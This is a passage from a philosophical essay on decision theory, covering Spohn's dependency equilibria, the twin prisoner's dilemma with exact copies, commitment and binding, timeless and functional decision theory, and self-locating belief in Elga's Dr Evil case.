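Correlation of this kind can help even causalists. In a game called Hawk and Dove, both players get 6 if both yield and nothing if neither does. If only one yields, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. Players who randomise independently can expect 14/3 each in equilibrium, but with a suitable mediator they can expect 21/4. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator doesn't help. If the mediator tells a player to cooperate, she may learn something about the other player's instructions, but whatever she learns, she gets 1 more by defecting. Joint defection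 is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium.

Spohn changes what a player compares when she considers switching acts. Let p be the joint probability distribution over both players' acts. Let h be an act that a player performs with positive probability, h′ any alternative, and k the other player's act. Each sum runs over k.

Correlated equilibrium: Σ p(k | h) × u(h, k) ≥ Σ p(k | h) × u(h′, k)

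Dependency equilibrium: Σ p(k | h) × u(h, k) ≥ Σ p(k | h′) × u(h′, k)

The same condition must hold for the other player. The formulas for correlated and dependency equilibria differ by a single prime. When a player considers switching from h to h′, she keeps the beliefs about the other player that went with h in a correlated equilibrium, but uses the beliefs that go with h′ in a dependency equilibrium.

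With the payoffs used here, the prisoner's dilemma has a dependency equilibrium for each x from 0 to 1. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| **Ann defects** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Ann cooperates with probability x, the sum of the top row. Given that she cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2, so cooperating has a conditional expected utility of 2 × (1 + x)/2, or 1 + x. Given that she defects, Bob cooperates with probability x/2, so defecting has a conditional expected utility of 1 + 2 × x/2, which is also 1 + x. Neither act is better for Ann, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for Bob.

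When x is 0, both players defect and each gets 1. When x is one half, their moves match with probability three quarters, and each expects 1.5. When x is 1, both cooperate and each gets 2. Spohn also found an asymmetric family, in which the players' expected payoffs are each between 1 and 2 and add up to 3.

The two acts tie because, as *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes, all strategies that a player gives positive probability must have the same conditional expected payoff. Here, the payoffs are equal only if the probability that Bob cooperates is higher by exactly one half when Ann cooperates than when she defects. This is the same threshold as in the causal calculation, and it holds throughout the family.

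At the ends of the family, one of the conditional probabilities is undefined. If Ann certainly cooperates, for example, calculating the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects would involve dividing by zero. Spohn avoids this by treating such cases as limits of distributions in which every outcome has positive probability. Joint cooperation is an equilibrium if, in the limit, each player is at most 50 per cent likely to cooperate given that the other defects. Joint defection is an equilibrium if each player is at most 50 per cent likely to cooperate given that the other cooperates.

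So the condition permits cooperation but does not require it. In a later paper with Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, Spohn notes that cooperation becomes rationally necessary if we add a rule that players choose a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. Some rule of this kind seems necessary, because dependency equilibria can be very bad. The same paper describes a game in which both players get 2 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. In one equilibrium, each player is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, so both expect to get nothing whichever option they choose.

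The formula for a dependency equilibrium is EDT's formula applied to both players. An evidentialist can use it without asking where the conditional probabilities come from. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends dependency equilibria to games in which players have private information, and proves that if the players' acts are independent, the equilibria are the standard ones for such games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) relates dependency equilibria to equilibria between learning agents. But a causalist can use the formula only if the conditional probabilities measure how one player's decision affects the other player. Spohn and his co-authors say that their equilibria fit naturally with EDT, but they also hope to satisfy causalists by explaining causally why the players' beliefs make their acts dependent. That explanation has to come from the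 double arrow.

### The hardest question

The 2003 paper includes a dialogue in which Spohn defends his view against a spokesman for received opinion. Spohn admits that he still feels the pull of that opinion strongly himself. The opponent eventually grants that the players' decisions were entangled to begin with. But suppose Ann, now sitting in her cell, finds that she is entangled with Bob. She is free to break the entanglement, and she does better if she does so and leaves Bob to cooperate alone. Bob can see this too, so the entanglement can't last. Spohn calls this "the hardest question of all".

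Spohn first concedes that the prisoner's dilemma differs from the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem. In those two, the player is committed to herself and would lose money without an early commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann is committed to Bob, and breaking her commitment harms him but apparently not herself. Spohn then asks why there shouldn't also be joint commitments that it would be irrational for each player to violate. The opponent replies only with three question marks, and Spohn falls back on the weaker claim that players may see their decisions as entangled and, while they do, can rationally cooperate, even if cooperation isn't the only rational option. In a shorter 2007 paper, he writes that players who break the entanglement defect, while those who maintain it can rationalise cooperating.

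Later in the dialogue, Spohn says that a departure from a dependency equilibrium has to stay within the entanglement. On this view, Ann can't compare joint cooperation with defecting against a Bob who still cooperates, because her decision to defect would have made Bob likely to defect too. This is a good answer only while the two decisions are still influencing each other. If Ann changes her mind after the cell door has closed, her new decision affects only her own act. A graph of her situation at that moment has no double arrow, and she gets 1 more by defecting whatever Bob has decided.

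The weaker claim may still serve Spohn's original purpose. Backward induction leads players to defect in all hundred rounds only if they are sure that both will defect in the last. If they might cooperate in the last round, and an earlier defection would destroy the entanglement between them, then defecting early could lose them that cooperation. Spohn expects joint commitments to gain force in this way when players meet repeatedly, though he leaves the details for later. But defecting in the last round can't forfeit any later cooperation, and the same is true of defecting in a game played only once.

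### Players who never communicate

The police keep the prisoners in separate cells so that they can't coordinate. Spohn grants that we may describe the prisoners as deciding independently, in which case the double arrow disappears and joint defection is the only rational outcome. He insists only that we don't have to. But a double arrow stands for causal influence, and whether there has been any depends on the prisoners' past, so they can't settle it by choosing a description.

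In the paper with Radzvilas and Rothfus, Spohn appeals to the two criminals' long career together before their arrest. It gave them plenty of opportunities to form entangled beliefs, which they need not give up in their cells. If they had discussed what to do in case of arrest, or had watched each other make up their minds about it, the double arrow would be reasonable. But their career could also have taught them the same habits of loyalty without any such exchange, and each might then apply those habits alone in a cell. In that case their decisions would be correlated only because their common past influenced both, and Ann's decision would not influence Bob's.

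Spohn doesn't always distinguish these cases. In 2003 he described influence flowing back and forth between the decisions, but in 2007 he called the decisions "somehow jointly caused" and the entanglement a common cause of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, a common cause supported taking one box because that cause was the player's own decision, which she was still making. But Ann can't now decide what her career with Bob was like. If that career connects their decisions, it has the same role as Eells's hidden factor, and she should defect.

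Spohn goes further in the dialogue and maintains that the players need no contact. He says the entanglement emerges with the situation, and asks why persons can't be entangled if photons can. The opponent finds this far-fetched and suspects that the players are just choosing whichever beliefs would make them better off. Spohn denies this, replying that the players believe they are both rational and that this belief has consequences.

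The consequences depend on what rationality requires. If it requires defection, two players who believe in each other's rationality will both expect defection, and mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Shared rationality also doesn't amount to influence. Two competent students who do the same multiplication will get the same answer, but neither affects the other's. Spohn makes similar objections to the symmetry argument, which he calls the mirror principle. He accepts its conclusion but thinks the argument avoids causal questions and fails to rule out mutual defection. His own account seems open to both objections when the players have never been in contact.

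### Copying before and after the decision

Spohn drew his graph for two different people. He did not propose the following extension of his theory to an exact copy. The extension's answer depends on whether the copying happens before or after the decision.

Suppose that a machine copies the player on Monday. On Tuesday, in separate but identical rooms, she and her copy each hear about the game for the first time and decide what to do. The state that the machine copied has an arrow to her decision and another to her copy's, and each decision has an arrow to one act. Nothing passes between the rooms, so there is no double arrow.

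This graph has the same structure as Eells's, with the copying in place of the hidden factor and the copy's decision in place of the prediction. The copy's decision stays as the copying left it whichever decision the player considers, so deciding to defect is worth 1 more than deciding to cooperate. The truncated reduction gives the same result, as it does on Eells's graph. So Spohn, like other causalists, should tell her to defect.

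The causal calculation depends on how much the player's own decision contributes to the copy's chance of cooperating, not on how strongly the two decisions are correlated. She needed that contribution to exceed one half, but it is zero, even though the correlation is as strong as it could be.

The condition for a dependency equilibrium favours cooperation more clearly here than it did with Ann and Bob. The copy is certain to do whatever the player does, so the conditional expected utilities are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, as under EDT. Joint cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium, and no extra rule is needed to select it. But these probabilities reflect the common origin of the two decisions, not any influence between them. Mutual cooperation therefore meets Spohn's formal condition but lacks the causal backing that was supposed to make the condition acceptable to causalists.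 *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* makes a related proposal without such backing. Its twins cooperate because each believes that the other is similar, and the post presents its equilibrium as one for agents who don't follow CDT.

Now suppose that the player hears about the game on Sunday and makes up her mind then. The machine copies her on Monday, along with the intention she has formed, and on Tuesday she and her copy carry it out. There is now only one decision, and it causes both acts. She and her copy each get 2 if she decides to cooperate and 1 if she decides to defect, so she should decide to cooperate.

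This graph is less controversial than Spohn's graph for Newcomb's problem. Every arrow runs forward in time, no double arrow is needed, and the decision clearly reaches the second act through the machine. Spohn's rules already allow one decision to settle several acts days or months ahead. The player's decision causes the copy's act whether she thinks of that act as her own or somebody else's. It also doesn't matter which of the two people on Tuesday she cares about, because either both get 2 or both get 1.

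The original would do even better, getting 3, if she defected and the copy cooperated, but she can't arrange this by planning ahead. The rooms match in every detail, so on Tuesday neither of them can tell which part of the plan applies to her. If one room had a label, they could tell, but they would no longer be exact copies.

A decision made on Sunday gives this result only if the player still holds to it on Tuesday. If she reconsiders in her room, she makes a new decision after the copying, and the graph with two decisions applies again. Ann had to worry that Bob would defect while she cooperated, but the player with an exact copy does not, because the copy will reconsider if and only if she does. If they do reconsider and follow CDT, they both get 1. Knowing this in advance is a good reason to decide firmly on Sunday, but it gives neither of them a causal reason to cooperate once they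 have started to reconsider.

If the player first hears of the game on Tuesday, Spohn could say, as he did about Newcomb's problem, that her rationality had committed her to cooperating long ago, and so before the copying. But here too, she may have had only a disposition, which the machine copied and which then led to two separate decisions. The claim is hardest to defend when an engineer loads the same new program into two computers and starts both at once. Neither program has considered anything before it starts, so there is no earlier decision to copy.

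A player might also be in the middle of deliberating when the machine copies her. Whatever she has concluded by then affects both her act and the copy's. She and the copy then finish deliberating separately, and each can affect only her own act. She should therefore try, on causal grounds, to finish deliberating before Monday.

### Binding oneself before the copying

An ordinary causalist can justify deciding early without drawing any decision nodes, provided that her decision is binding. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses agents who can bind themselves, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action. Suppose that on Sunday the player could take a pill that would cause her, and any copy of her, to cooperate on Tuesday. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each of them. Without the pill, she expects both to follow CDT and defect, which is worth 1 to each. According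 to CDT, she should take the pill, even if taking it lowers her utility by any amount less than one unit.

Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding. An agent might have an extra option, such as the pill, that leads directly to the outcome of a plan, or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she has planned. He argues that willpower doesn't help an agent who follows standard decision theory. If her plan agrees with what the theory will recommend at each step, she would have carried it out anyway. If her plan conflicts with the theory and she sticks to it, she is no longer following the theory.

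A causalist who relies on resolve alone therefore can't both cooperate and follow CDT on Tuesday. Spohn's agent is supposed to cooperate without a pill. When the opponent in the dialogue suggests that a player should arrange some outside pressure, such as a friend who will return the money if she breaks her word, Spohn says he does not understand the suggestion. He is committed "merely by the insight" that it is rational to be committed. Both kinds of causalist want to settle on Sunday what will happen in both rooms, but they disagree about whether that decision still has any authority on Tuesday if only the player's resolve keeps it in place.

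A defender of ordinary CDT could also accept the bad result and blame the circumstances. In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed agents whom decision theory leads to disaster through a series of sensible choices. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple and will have her expelled from Eden if she accepts infinitely many. Each slice is worth having whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. She would avoid expulsion if she could bind herself to stop after some finite number. They concluded that her situation is at fault, not the theory. Meacham calls this idea the Binding Principle, which says that if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. By this standard, the low payoff of causalists who play against their copies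 is no objection to CDT, because they would have bound themselves before the copying if they could, and so avoided it.

Meacham argues that the principle is false. Even if it is true, it only excuses the causalist's payoff of 1 and does not give anyone a reason to cooperate on Tuesday.

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to extend the benefits of commitment to acts themselves, an idea he developed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and returned to in a 1989 paper on Newcomb's predictor. As Parfit (2001) summarises his view, we should try to have the dispositions that are most beneficial to have, rather than try to benefit ourselves with each act. An act can be rational because it comes from such a disposition, even when we know that the act is worse for us. Before the copying, a disposition to cooperate with exact copies is well worth having. On Gauthier's view, a player who has it can rationally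 cooperate on Tuesday, although defecting would get her 1 more.

Parfit describes this as a revision of the standard theory of self-interest, under which an act is rational only if it is expected to be best for the agent. It revises CDT for the same reason, since CDT can recommend acquiring the disposition on Sunday without recommending the act it leads to. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accordingly lists Gauthier, Spohn and Meacham among the forerunners of functional decision theory, which its supporters offer as an alternative to CDT.

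Even a real opportunity to bind herself comes too late for a player who learns of the game only after the copying. Suppose that each room on Tuesday contains one of the pills. The player knows that if she takes hers, her copy will take the other, but her taking it doesn't cause the copy to do so. The pill now controls only her own move. Whatever the copy does, she gets 1 more by leaving the pill and defecting, so she faces the original dilemma again in deciding whether to take it.

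She could have protected herself without foreseeing this particular game. A causalist who thinks that somebody might one day copy her has a reason to bind herself now to cooperate with any future exact copy, as long as the drawbacks of doing so are small enough. Those copies would inherit the commitment. But she has no causal reason to include copies that already exist, because nothing she does now will change how they act. If she binds herself today on causal grounds alone, she will cooperate with a copy made tomorrow and defect against one made yesterday, even if both are certain to make the same move as she does.

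## Choosing the output of a shared decision procedure

If the player first hears of the game after the copying, she had made no decision for the machine to copy, and nothing she does in her room can change what happens in her copy's. Some authors reply that it doesn't matter when the copying happened. The player and her copy run the same decision procedure on the same inputs, and on this view she is choosing what that procedure returns.

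The graph for this proposal has one node for the procedure's output, with arrows to the player's act and the copy's act. Both acts have arrows to the player's payoff. If she sets the procedure's output to "cooperate", she and her copy both cooperate and she gets 2. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 1, so cooperating is better by 1. But if she sets only her own act, the copy's act doesn't change, and defecting is better by 1, as in the usual causalist calculation.

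### A node without a date

Spohn's proposal is easy to confuse with this one because his decision node is also above the act in the graph. But his node stands for one person's state of mind at one time and can affect only what happens afterwards, whereas a procedure is a function or rule that any number of machines can follow. When the copying comes before the decision, defecting is the better choice under Spohn's kind of graph, but cooperating is better under the new graph, which still has a single procedure node.

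The LessWrong post *Decision theory* similarly distinguishes an agent who imagines changing its physical "innards" from one who imagines changing the result of a "Platonic mathematical computation". Both would take one box if the predictor scanned their brains, because the innards affect the scan. But a copy that already exists has separate innards, so an agent who imagines changing only its own has no reason to cooperate with the copy.

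*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) defends adding an abstract node to the causal graph even though the copies already have a physical common cause. Its example is two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose someone has heard from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a probability of one half. She also knows the complete physical state of both calculators. Their only physical common cause is the factory that made them, and once she knows their states, learning about the factory gives her no further information about the displays. An ordinary causal graph would therefore treat the displays as independent, with a 25 per cent chance that the calculator in Mongolia shows the larger number and the one on Neptune the smaller. A ticket that paid $100 if this happened would then be worth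 $25. But she shouldn't pay even ten cents for it, because the calculators will almost certainly show the same answer.

Her remaining uncertainty is about arithmetic, and it affects both displays in the same way. Yudkowsky represents this uncertainty with a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. Similarly, the player in the twin dilemma could inspect every transistor in her copy's computer without working out what the copy will do, and still be sure that it will do whatever she does.

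This is a good reason to include the node in a model of her beliefs, but it doesn't show that the node is a cause, and Yudkowsky doesn't think it is. He writes that our uncertainty about a computation "exhibits causelike behavior", meaning that the rules for reasoning about causes also work for it. He warns against reading the graph as if the answer to a sum physically changed a calculator's screen. Someone who immediately knew everything that followed from her beliefs would not need the node.

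### Timeless and functional decision theory

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains an early version of the idea. Drescher departs from CDT by counting causation as only one way an act can be a means to an end, so cooperating could be a means to the copy's cooperation without causing it.

Yudkowsky called his own version timeless decision theory. His post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* sums it up as "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". A computation in his sense includes its inputs, so 678 × 987 is a computation with only one result, while multiplication is an algorithm whose results vary with the numbers. An exact copy therefore runs the same computation as the player.

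Timeless Decision Theory also covers other computations that depend on the agent's own. Drescher objected to this part in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). When two agents are merely similar, it is hard to say which computations depend on which, but this difficulty doesn't arise with an exact copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares later developed the proposal into functional decision theory (FDT). In simplified notation, an agent who has observed x chooses the option a that maximises one of these quantities:

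CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x)

FDT: E(V | do(Procedure(x) = a))

V is the agent's utility, E denotes expected value, and "do" marks an intervention. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes on her act and takes her observations as given. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on her decision procedure's output for input x, and doesn't otherwise take x as given.

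Causal decision theory and FDT also treat observations differently. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicts that the player will leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. A causalist who sees the million takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An FDT agent who sees the million leaves the thousand behind. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent values a procedure that returns "one box" at about $990,000 and one that returns "both boxes" at about $11,000, because with the latter she would probably have found the million missing. In the twin dilemma, the player observes nothing that depends on her choice, so the only difference that matters is that FDT intervenes on the output of the decision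 procedure instead of on the act.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the procedure and its runs "subjunctive dependence". Two calculators that work out 6288 + 1048 depend in this way on the same sum, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common history. A scribe who copies one calculator's display also depends on that calculator in this way, so causal dependence is a special case. If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other in this way, because changing the colour of one would leave the other pink. The gene in the smoking case doesn't depend on the agent's procedure either, so FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

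Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT a "cousin of CDT" but also an entirely new theory and an alternative to both CDT and EDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that many causalists already define an act's expected utility by what would happen if the agent performed it. If Yudkowsky and Soares meant only that the copy would cooperate if the player did, FDT would be a special case of CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if the agent acted in a given way.

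He argues that it can't be a special case, because FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by situations in which the agent doesn't perform it. Suppose a blackmailer sends a letter only when she predicts that the recipient will pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Under FDT, someone who has received the letter should refuse, because if the procedure returned "refuse", the blackmailer would not have sent the letter and the recipient would have had nothing to refuse.

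### A node for the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the two ways FDT departs from CDT. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent that determines how it responds to its other causes. For an act, this parent is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the rule to the act and, through the mechanism behind the prediction, to what the predictor does. An agent who intervenes on the rule therefore takes one box.

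The same move does not yield cooperation with a copy. In the physical graph of the twin dilemma, one arrow runs from the shared source code to the rule that the player's computer produces, and another runs to the rule that her twin's computer produces. If she changes the rule in her own computer, the rule in her twin's computer stays the same, and so does her twin's choice. She therefore gets 1 more by adopting a rule that defects.

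To get cooperation, MacDermott and colleagues draw a second graph with an arrow from the agent's rule to her twin's. Intervening on her rule now means changing how the source code turns into a rule in every computer that runs it. They call this a logical-causal model because the intervention is on an abstract variable. They call an agent updateless if she chooses a whole rule without taking her observations as given, and updateful if she takes them as given. They then compare the choices that follow from each combination of model and agent.

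| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A causalist can therefore choose rules instead of acts, and ignore her observations when choosing, and still not cooperate with her twin. She will cooperate only if she also treats the other computer's output as logically dependent on the output she chooses for the decision procedure.

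MacDermott and colleagues propose treating FDT as a version of CDT with a different notion of causality. This comes closer to a causalist defence of cooperation than anything in Yudkowsky and Soares. But they admit that FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can yet say how an agent would find out which logical arrows to draw. An agent could in principle find out which physical arrows to draw by running a randomised trial on agents like herself.

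### Poellinger's undirected link

Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* and arrives at one-boxing without giving the act and the prediction a common cause. He had earlier objected, in his dissertation, that Spohn's common cause adds a predisposition to Nozick's story and turns making a decision into discovering what one was already inclined to do.

Poellinger's own graph connects the act to the prediction with an undirected line, which he calls an epistemic contour, to represent the knowledge that the two always match. An intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the player's deliberation to her act but doesn't cut this line. So the prediction changes with the act, and the contents of the opaque box depend on the prediction. The dissertation applies the same structure to two prisoners who believe that they think alike, perhaps because they follow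 the same gang code. For an exact copy, this structure gives cooperating a value of 2 and defecting a value of 1.

Poellinger builds on causal models but says that the line is not causal. A causal decision theorist will ask why the line should survive an intervention when the correlation between smoking and the gene does not. Poellinger answers that in medical cases, research may reveal a true common cause, and a free choice would cancel its influence on the act, while in the prisoner's dilemma there is nothing more to know. This answer doesn't work for an exact copy, because the player knows the common cause from the start. The machine that copied her gave both players the same program.

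His other examples of such lines also differ from the twin dilemma. One connects the share of a country's soil covered by buildings and roads to the share that isn't. Nobody can change one share without changing the other, because both figures describe the same fact. In the dilemma, however, the two players' moves are separate events. If someone pushed the player's hand onto the other button, that would change her move without changing her copy's.

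### If the procedure returned something else

If the procedure returns "cooperate" for the twin dilemma, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To evaluate defecting, an FDT agent then has to ask what would happen if the procedure returned "defect", which is like asking what would happen if the sum were something else. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no satisfactory account of such questions exists, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT.

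Schwarz explains why the gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something impossible in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if the procedure returned "defect", her copy would both defect and cooperate. She could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences, but then her degrees of belief would violate the ordinary laws of probability. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed, because if the procedure gave a different answer to this problem, it might also give different answers to others.

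Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something possible, namely that she is the kind of agent who defects. That makes sense, but in the twin dilemma it leaves open what her copy would do, which is the point in dispute. Her copy would defect too if she had been that kind of agent before the copying, but it would still be the kind that cooperates if something had changed her afterward.

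Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causalists have the same problem. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet CDT requires her to imagine performing the others. They argue that any principled objection to her controlling the procedure's output would also show that she doesn't control her own act.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a causalist can describe a small physical change that would make the player act differently, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in her computer. But no physical change would make the function return something else. The damaged computer would stop computing that function, and the copy's computer would be unaffected.

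Yudkowsky gives a better answer by pointing out that while the player is deliberating, she doesn't know what the procedure will return, so either output is possible as far as she knows. She can consider what would follow from each, much as someone who hasn't yet worked out a sum can consider what would follow if it came to 669,168.

This gives the numbers 2 and 1 a clear meaning, but one that evidentialists can accept. They are the payoffs she should expect on learning that the procedure returns "cooperate" or "defect", and EDT uses the same numbers. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless form of EDT, which needs only correlations and no logical arrows, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. This is a problem for anyone who hoped to defend cooperation on causal grounds. Causalists objected to EDT because an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause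 it, and the same could be true of a procedure's output.

### Changing a rule that two players share

Another way to defend the procedure node is to adopt an interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. X need not be a physical object. A change in interest rates, for example, can affect how many houses people build. So the objection that functions are too abstract to cause events is not decisive by itself, and the defense depends on whether anyone could change the procedure.

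Poellinger's dissertation notes that causal modellers deliberately leave logical and mathematical relations out of their graphs, because an intervention could cut an arrow that stood for one of them, and paradoxes would follow. Nobody can change what a function returns, but people can change which function a computer runs. A defender of the procedure node could therefore let it stand for which rule both players follow, an ordinary fact about the world that could have been otherwise.

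Suppose an engineer has a thousand pairs of identical programs, and each program is about to play the game against its twin. She picks one program from each pair and tosses a coin to decide its move, leaving the other alone. If a fraction q of the untouched programs cooperate, the programs she makes cooperate get 2q on average, and those she makes defect get 1 + 2q. MacDermott and colleagues describe this kind of trial as a way to learn the numbers used in CDT calculations. If she instead tosses one coin for each pair and installs the same rule in both programs, programs in the pairs that cooperate get 2 each, and those in the pairs that defect get 1.

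Both experiments are possible, and neither requires imagining that a function returned a different output. By the interventionist standard, the rule that a pair shares is a cause of both moves. So the objection that an abstract procedure can't be a cause fails if "procedure" means a shared rule, though it still holds if it means the function itself.

But the player, unlike an engineer with access to both computers, deliberates in only one of them, and any physical disturbance that changed her decision after the copying would not change her copy's. Her choice therefore seems to correspond to the experiment in which the engineer changes one program.

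Causalists who use interventionist models build this restriction into what they count as an option. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes the usual approach, which represents each option as an outside cause that determines the act. Normally this cause provides no evidence about anything the act doesn't affect. The agent can therefore use EDT's formula, choosing the option with the highest conditional expected utility, and still smoke in the gene case. In the twin dilemma, the formalism doesn't settle where the arrow from the outside cause goes. If it goes only to the player's act, the cause provides no evidence about the copy, and she should defect. She should cooperate, by the same formula, if the arrow goes to the shared rule instead.

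Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, distinguishes intervening on everyone's decision rule from intervening on one agent's act. A causal model can be used for both, but they address different questions. To measure how good a decision theory is, he imagines enforcing it across a whole population, for instance through education. The theory he proposes, however, tells each agent to maximise a subjective model of her own counterfactual utility. He shows that, under certain assumptions, this theory does best by the population-wide measure.

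A defender of FDT can reply that the player hasn't replaced one program from outside either. Nothing disturbs her deliberation, and the same reasoning is going on in the other room. Yudkowsky invites the causalist to test the theory by trying the other option once, out of curiosity. If the player cooperates for that reason, her copy is curious at the same moment and cooperates too, so she gets 2, as his theory predicts. He also lets the causalist answer that the proper test is to have some outside force press the button. He concedes that no observation could decide between the theories, because each correctly predicts the outcome of the act the agent performs, and they disagree only about the acts she doesn't perform.

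Deliberating as if one were choosing for everyone who uses the same decision procedure has strange consequences outside the twin dilemma. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father once faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A causalist will point out that he already exists and nothing he decides now can affect his father's choice.

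With an exact copy, it is harder to say which deliberation belongs to the player. The man knows that he is the son, and the engineer can tell the two computers apart, but the player has exactly the same evidence as her copy. So when the causalist tells her that she controls only the move in her own room, she cannot know which room that is.

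## Not knowing which copy you are

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is within the world. Someone can know all the other facts and still be unsure of this one. On Tuesday, the player may know that the original is in one room and the duplicate in the other, and still not know which of them she is. Both remember the same childhood and walking up to the machine on Monday, though only the original experienced these things. Causalists usually work out what the player should do as if she knew which one she was. If she doesn't, she may not know what her act will cause, and a causalist has to allow for that as for any other uncertainty.

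### The indifference principle

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines that Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. His opponents, who he knows never lie, tell him in a message that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences as Dr Evil and is now reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender within ten minutes.

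Dr Evil remembers a long career as Dr Evil, but so does the duplicate, whose memories mislead him about who he is. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should think it equally likely that he is Dr Evil or the duplicate, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Elga derives this from a general principle about centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time picked out, so it specifies somebody's exact situation. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the two individuals can't tell their situations apart. The indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. It doesn't require anyone to give even odds to being a lone brain in a vat, because a world in which she is one is a different possible world from the one she believes she lives in.

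The argument for the principle uses a biased coin. While a man called Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes up, his credence in heads should be 0.1. If he then learned that he was Al, it should still be 0.1, because the coin had no effect on the duplication. Elga's third premise is more controversial. Suppose Al learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga holds that his credence in heads should again be 0.1. If s is Al's credence that he is Al, his credence in heads after learning this is

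0.1s / (0.1s + 0.9(1 − s))

This equals 0.1 only if s is one half.

To support the third premise, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two men wakes up, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes up knows that one of these has happened. But he already knew the night before that somebody would wake up with these memories, so Elga thinks he has learned nothing about the coin. If he trusted his memories enough to set s at 0.9, he would be 50 per cent confident that the coin had landed heads, even though the chance of heads was only 10 per cent.

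A critic can reply that this argument is circular. Someone who has a reason to think he is Al also has a reason, in the changed story, to think that the coin landed heads. Elga can deny that waking up is evidence about the coin only if Al's memories give him no reason to think he is Al, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

Weatherson (2005) raises several other problems in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* He thinks indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty, treating someone who has no basis for any particular probability as if she had a basis for equal ones. He also imagines that Dr Evil makes infinitely many numbered duplicates. The principle then gives each number a probability of zero, although everyone certainly has some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities, even infinitely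 many, add up to the probability that one of them is true. This problem doesn't arise with only two copies.

Another of Weatherson's objections does apply to Ann's case. Elga assumes that two people with the same experiences have the same evidence. But according to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a person's evidence depends on what she knows. If so, Ann might have evidence that she is Ann, while her copy lacks it. The copy feels just as sure of being Ann, but she can't know it because she is wrong.

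### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Suppose Elga is right, and Ann and her copy are each unsure which of the two they are. Suppose also that each has an indexical preference, meaning a preference for what happens to "me", whoever that turns out to be. Let p be the player's credence that she is Ann. If she is Ann, the other player cooperates with probability a, and if she is the copy, the other player cooperates with probability b. Then

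U(cooperate) = p × 2a + (1 − p) × 2b

U(defect) = p(1 + 2a) + (1 − p)(1 + 2b)

Defecting gets her 1 more than cooperating, whether she is Ann or the copy. If p is her credence that she is Ann, the expected difference is p + (1 − p), which is always 1. So she should defect whatever her credence is.

Dr Evil's uncertainty matters because surrendering would mean giving up his plans if he is on the moon, but would save him from torture if he is in the replica. The player's two rooms don't differ in this way, because in either one she loses 1 by cooperating and the benefit goes to somebody else.

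### Working for Ann

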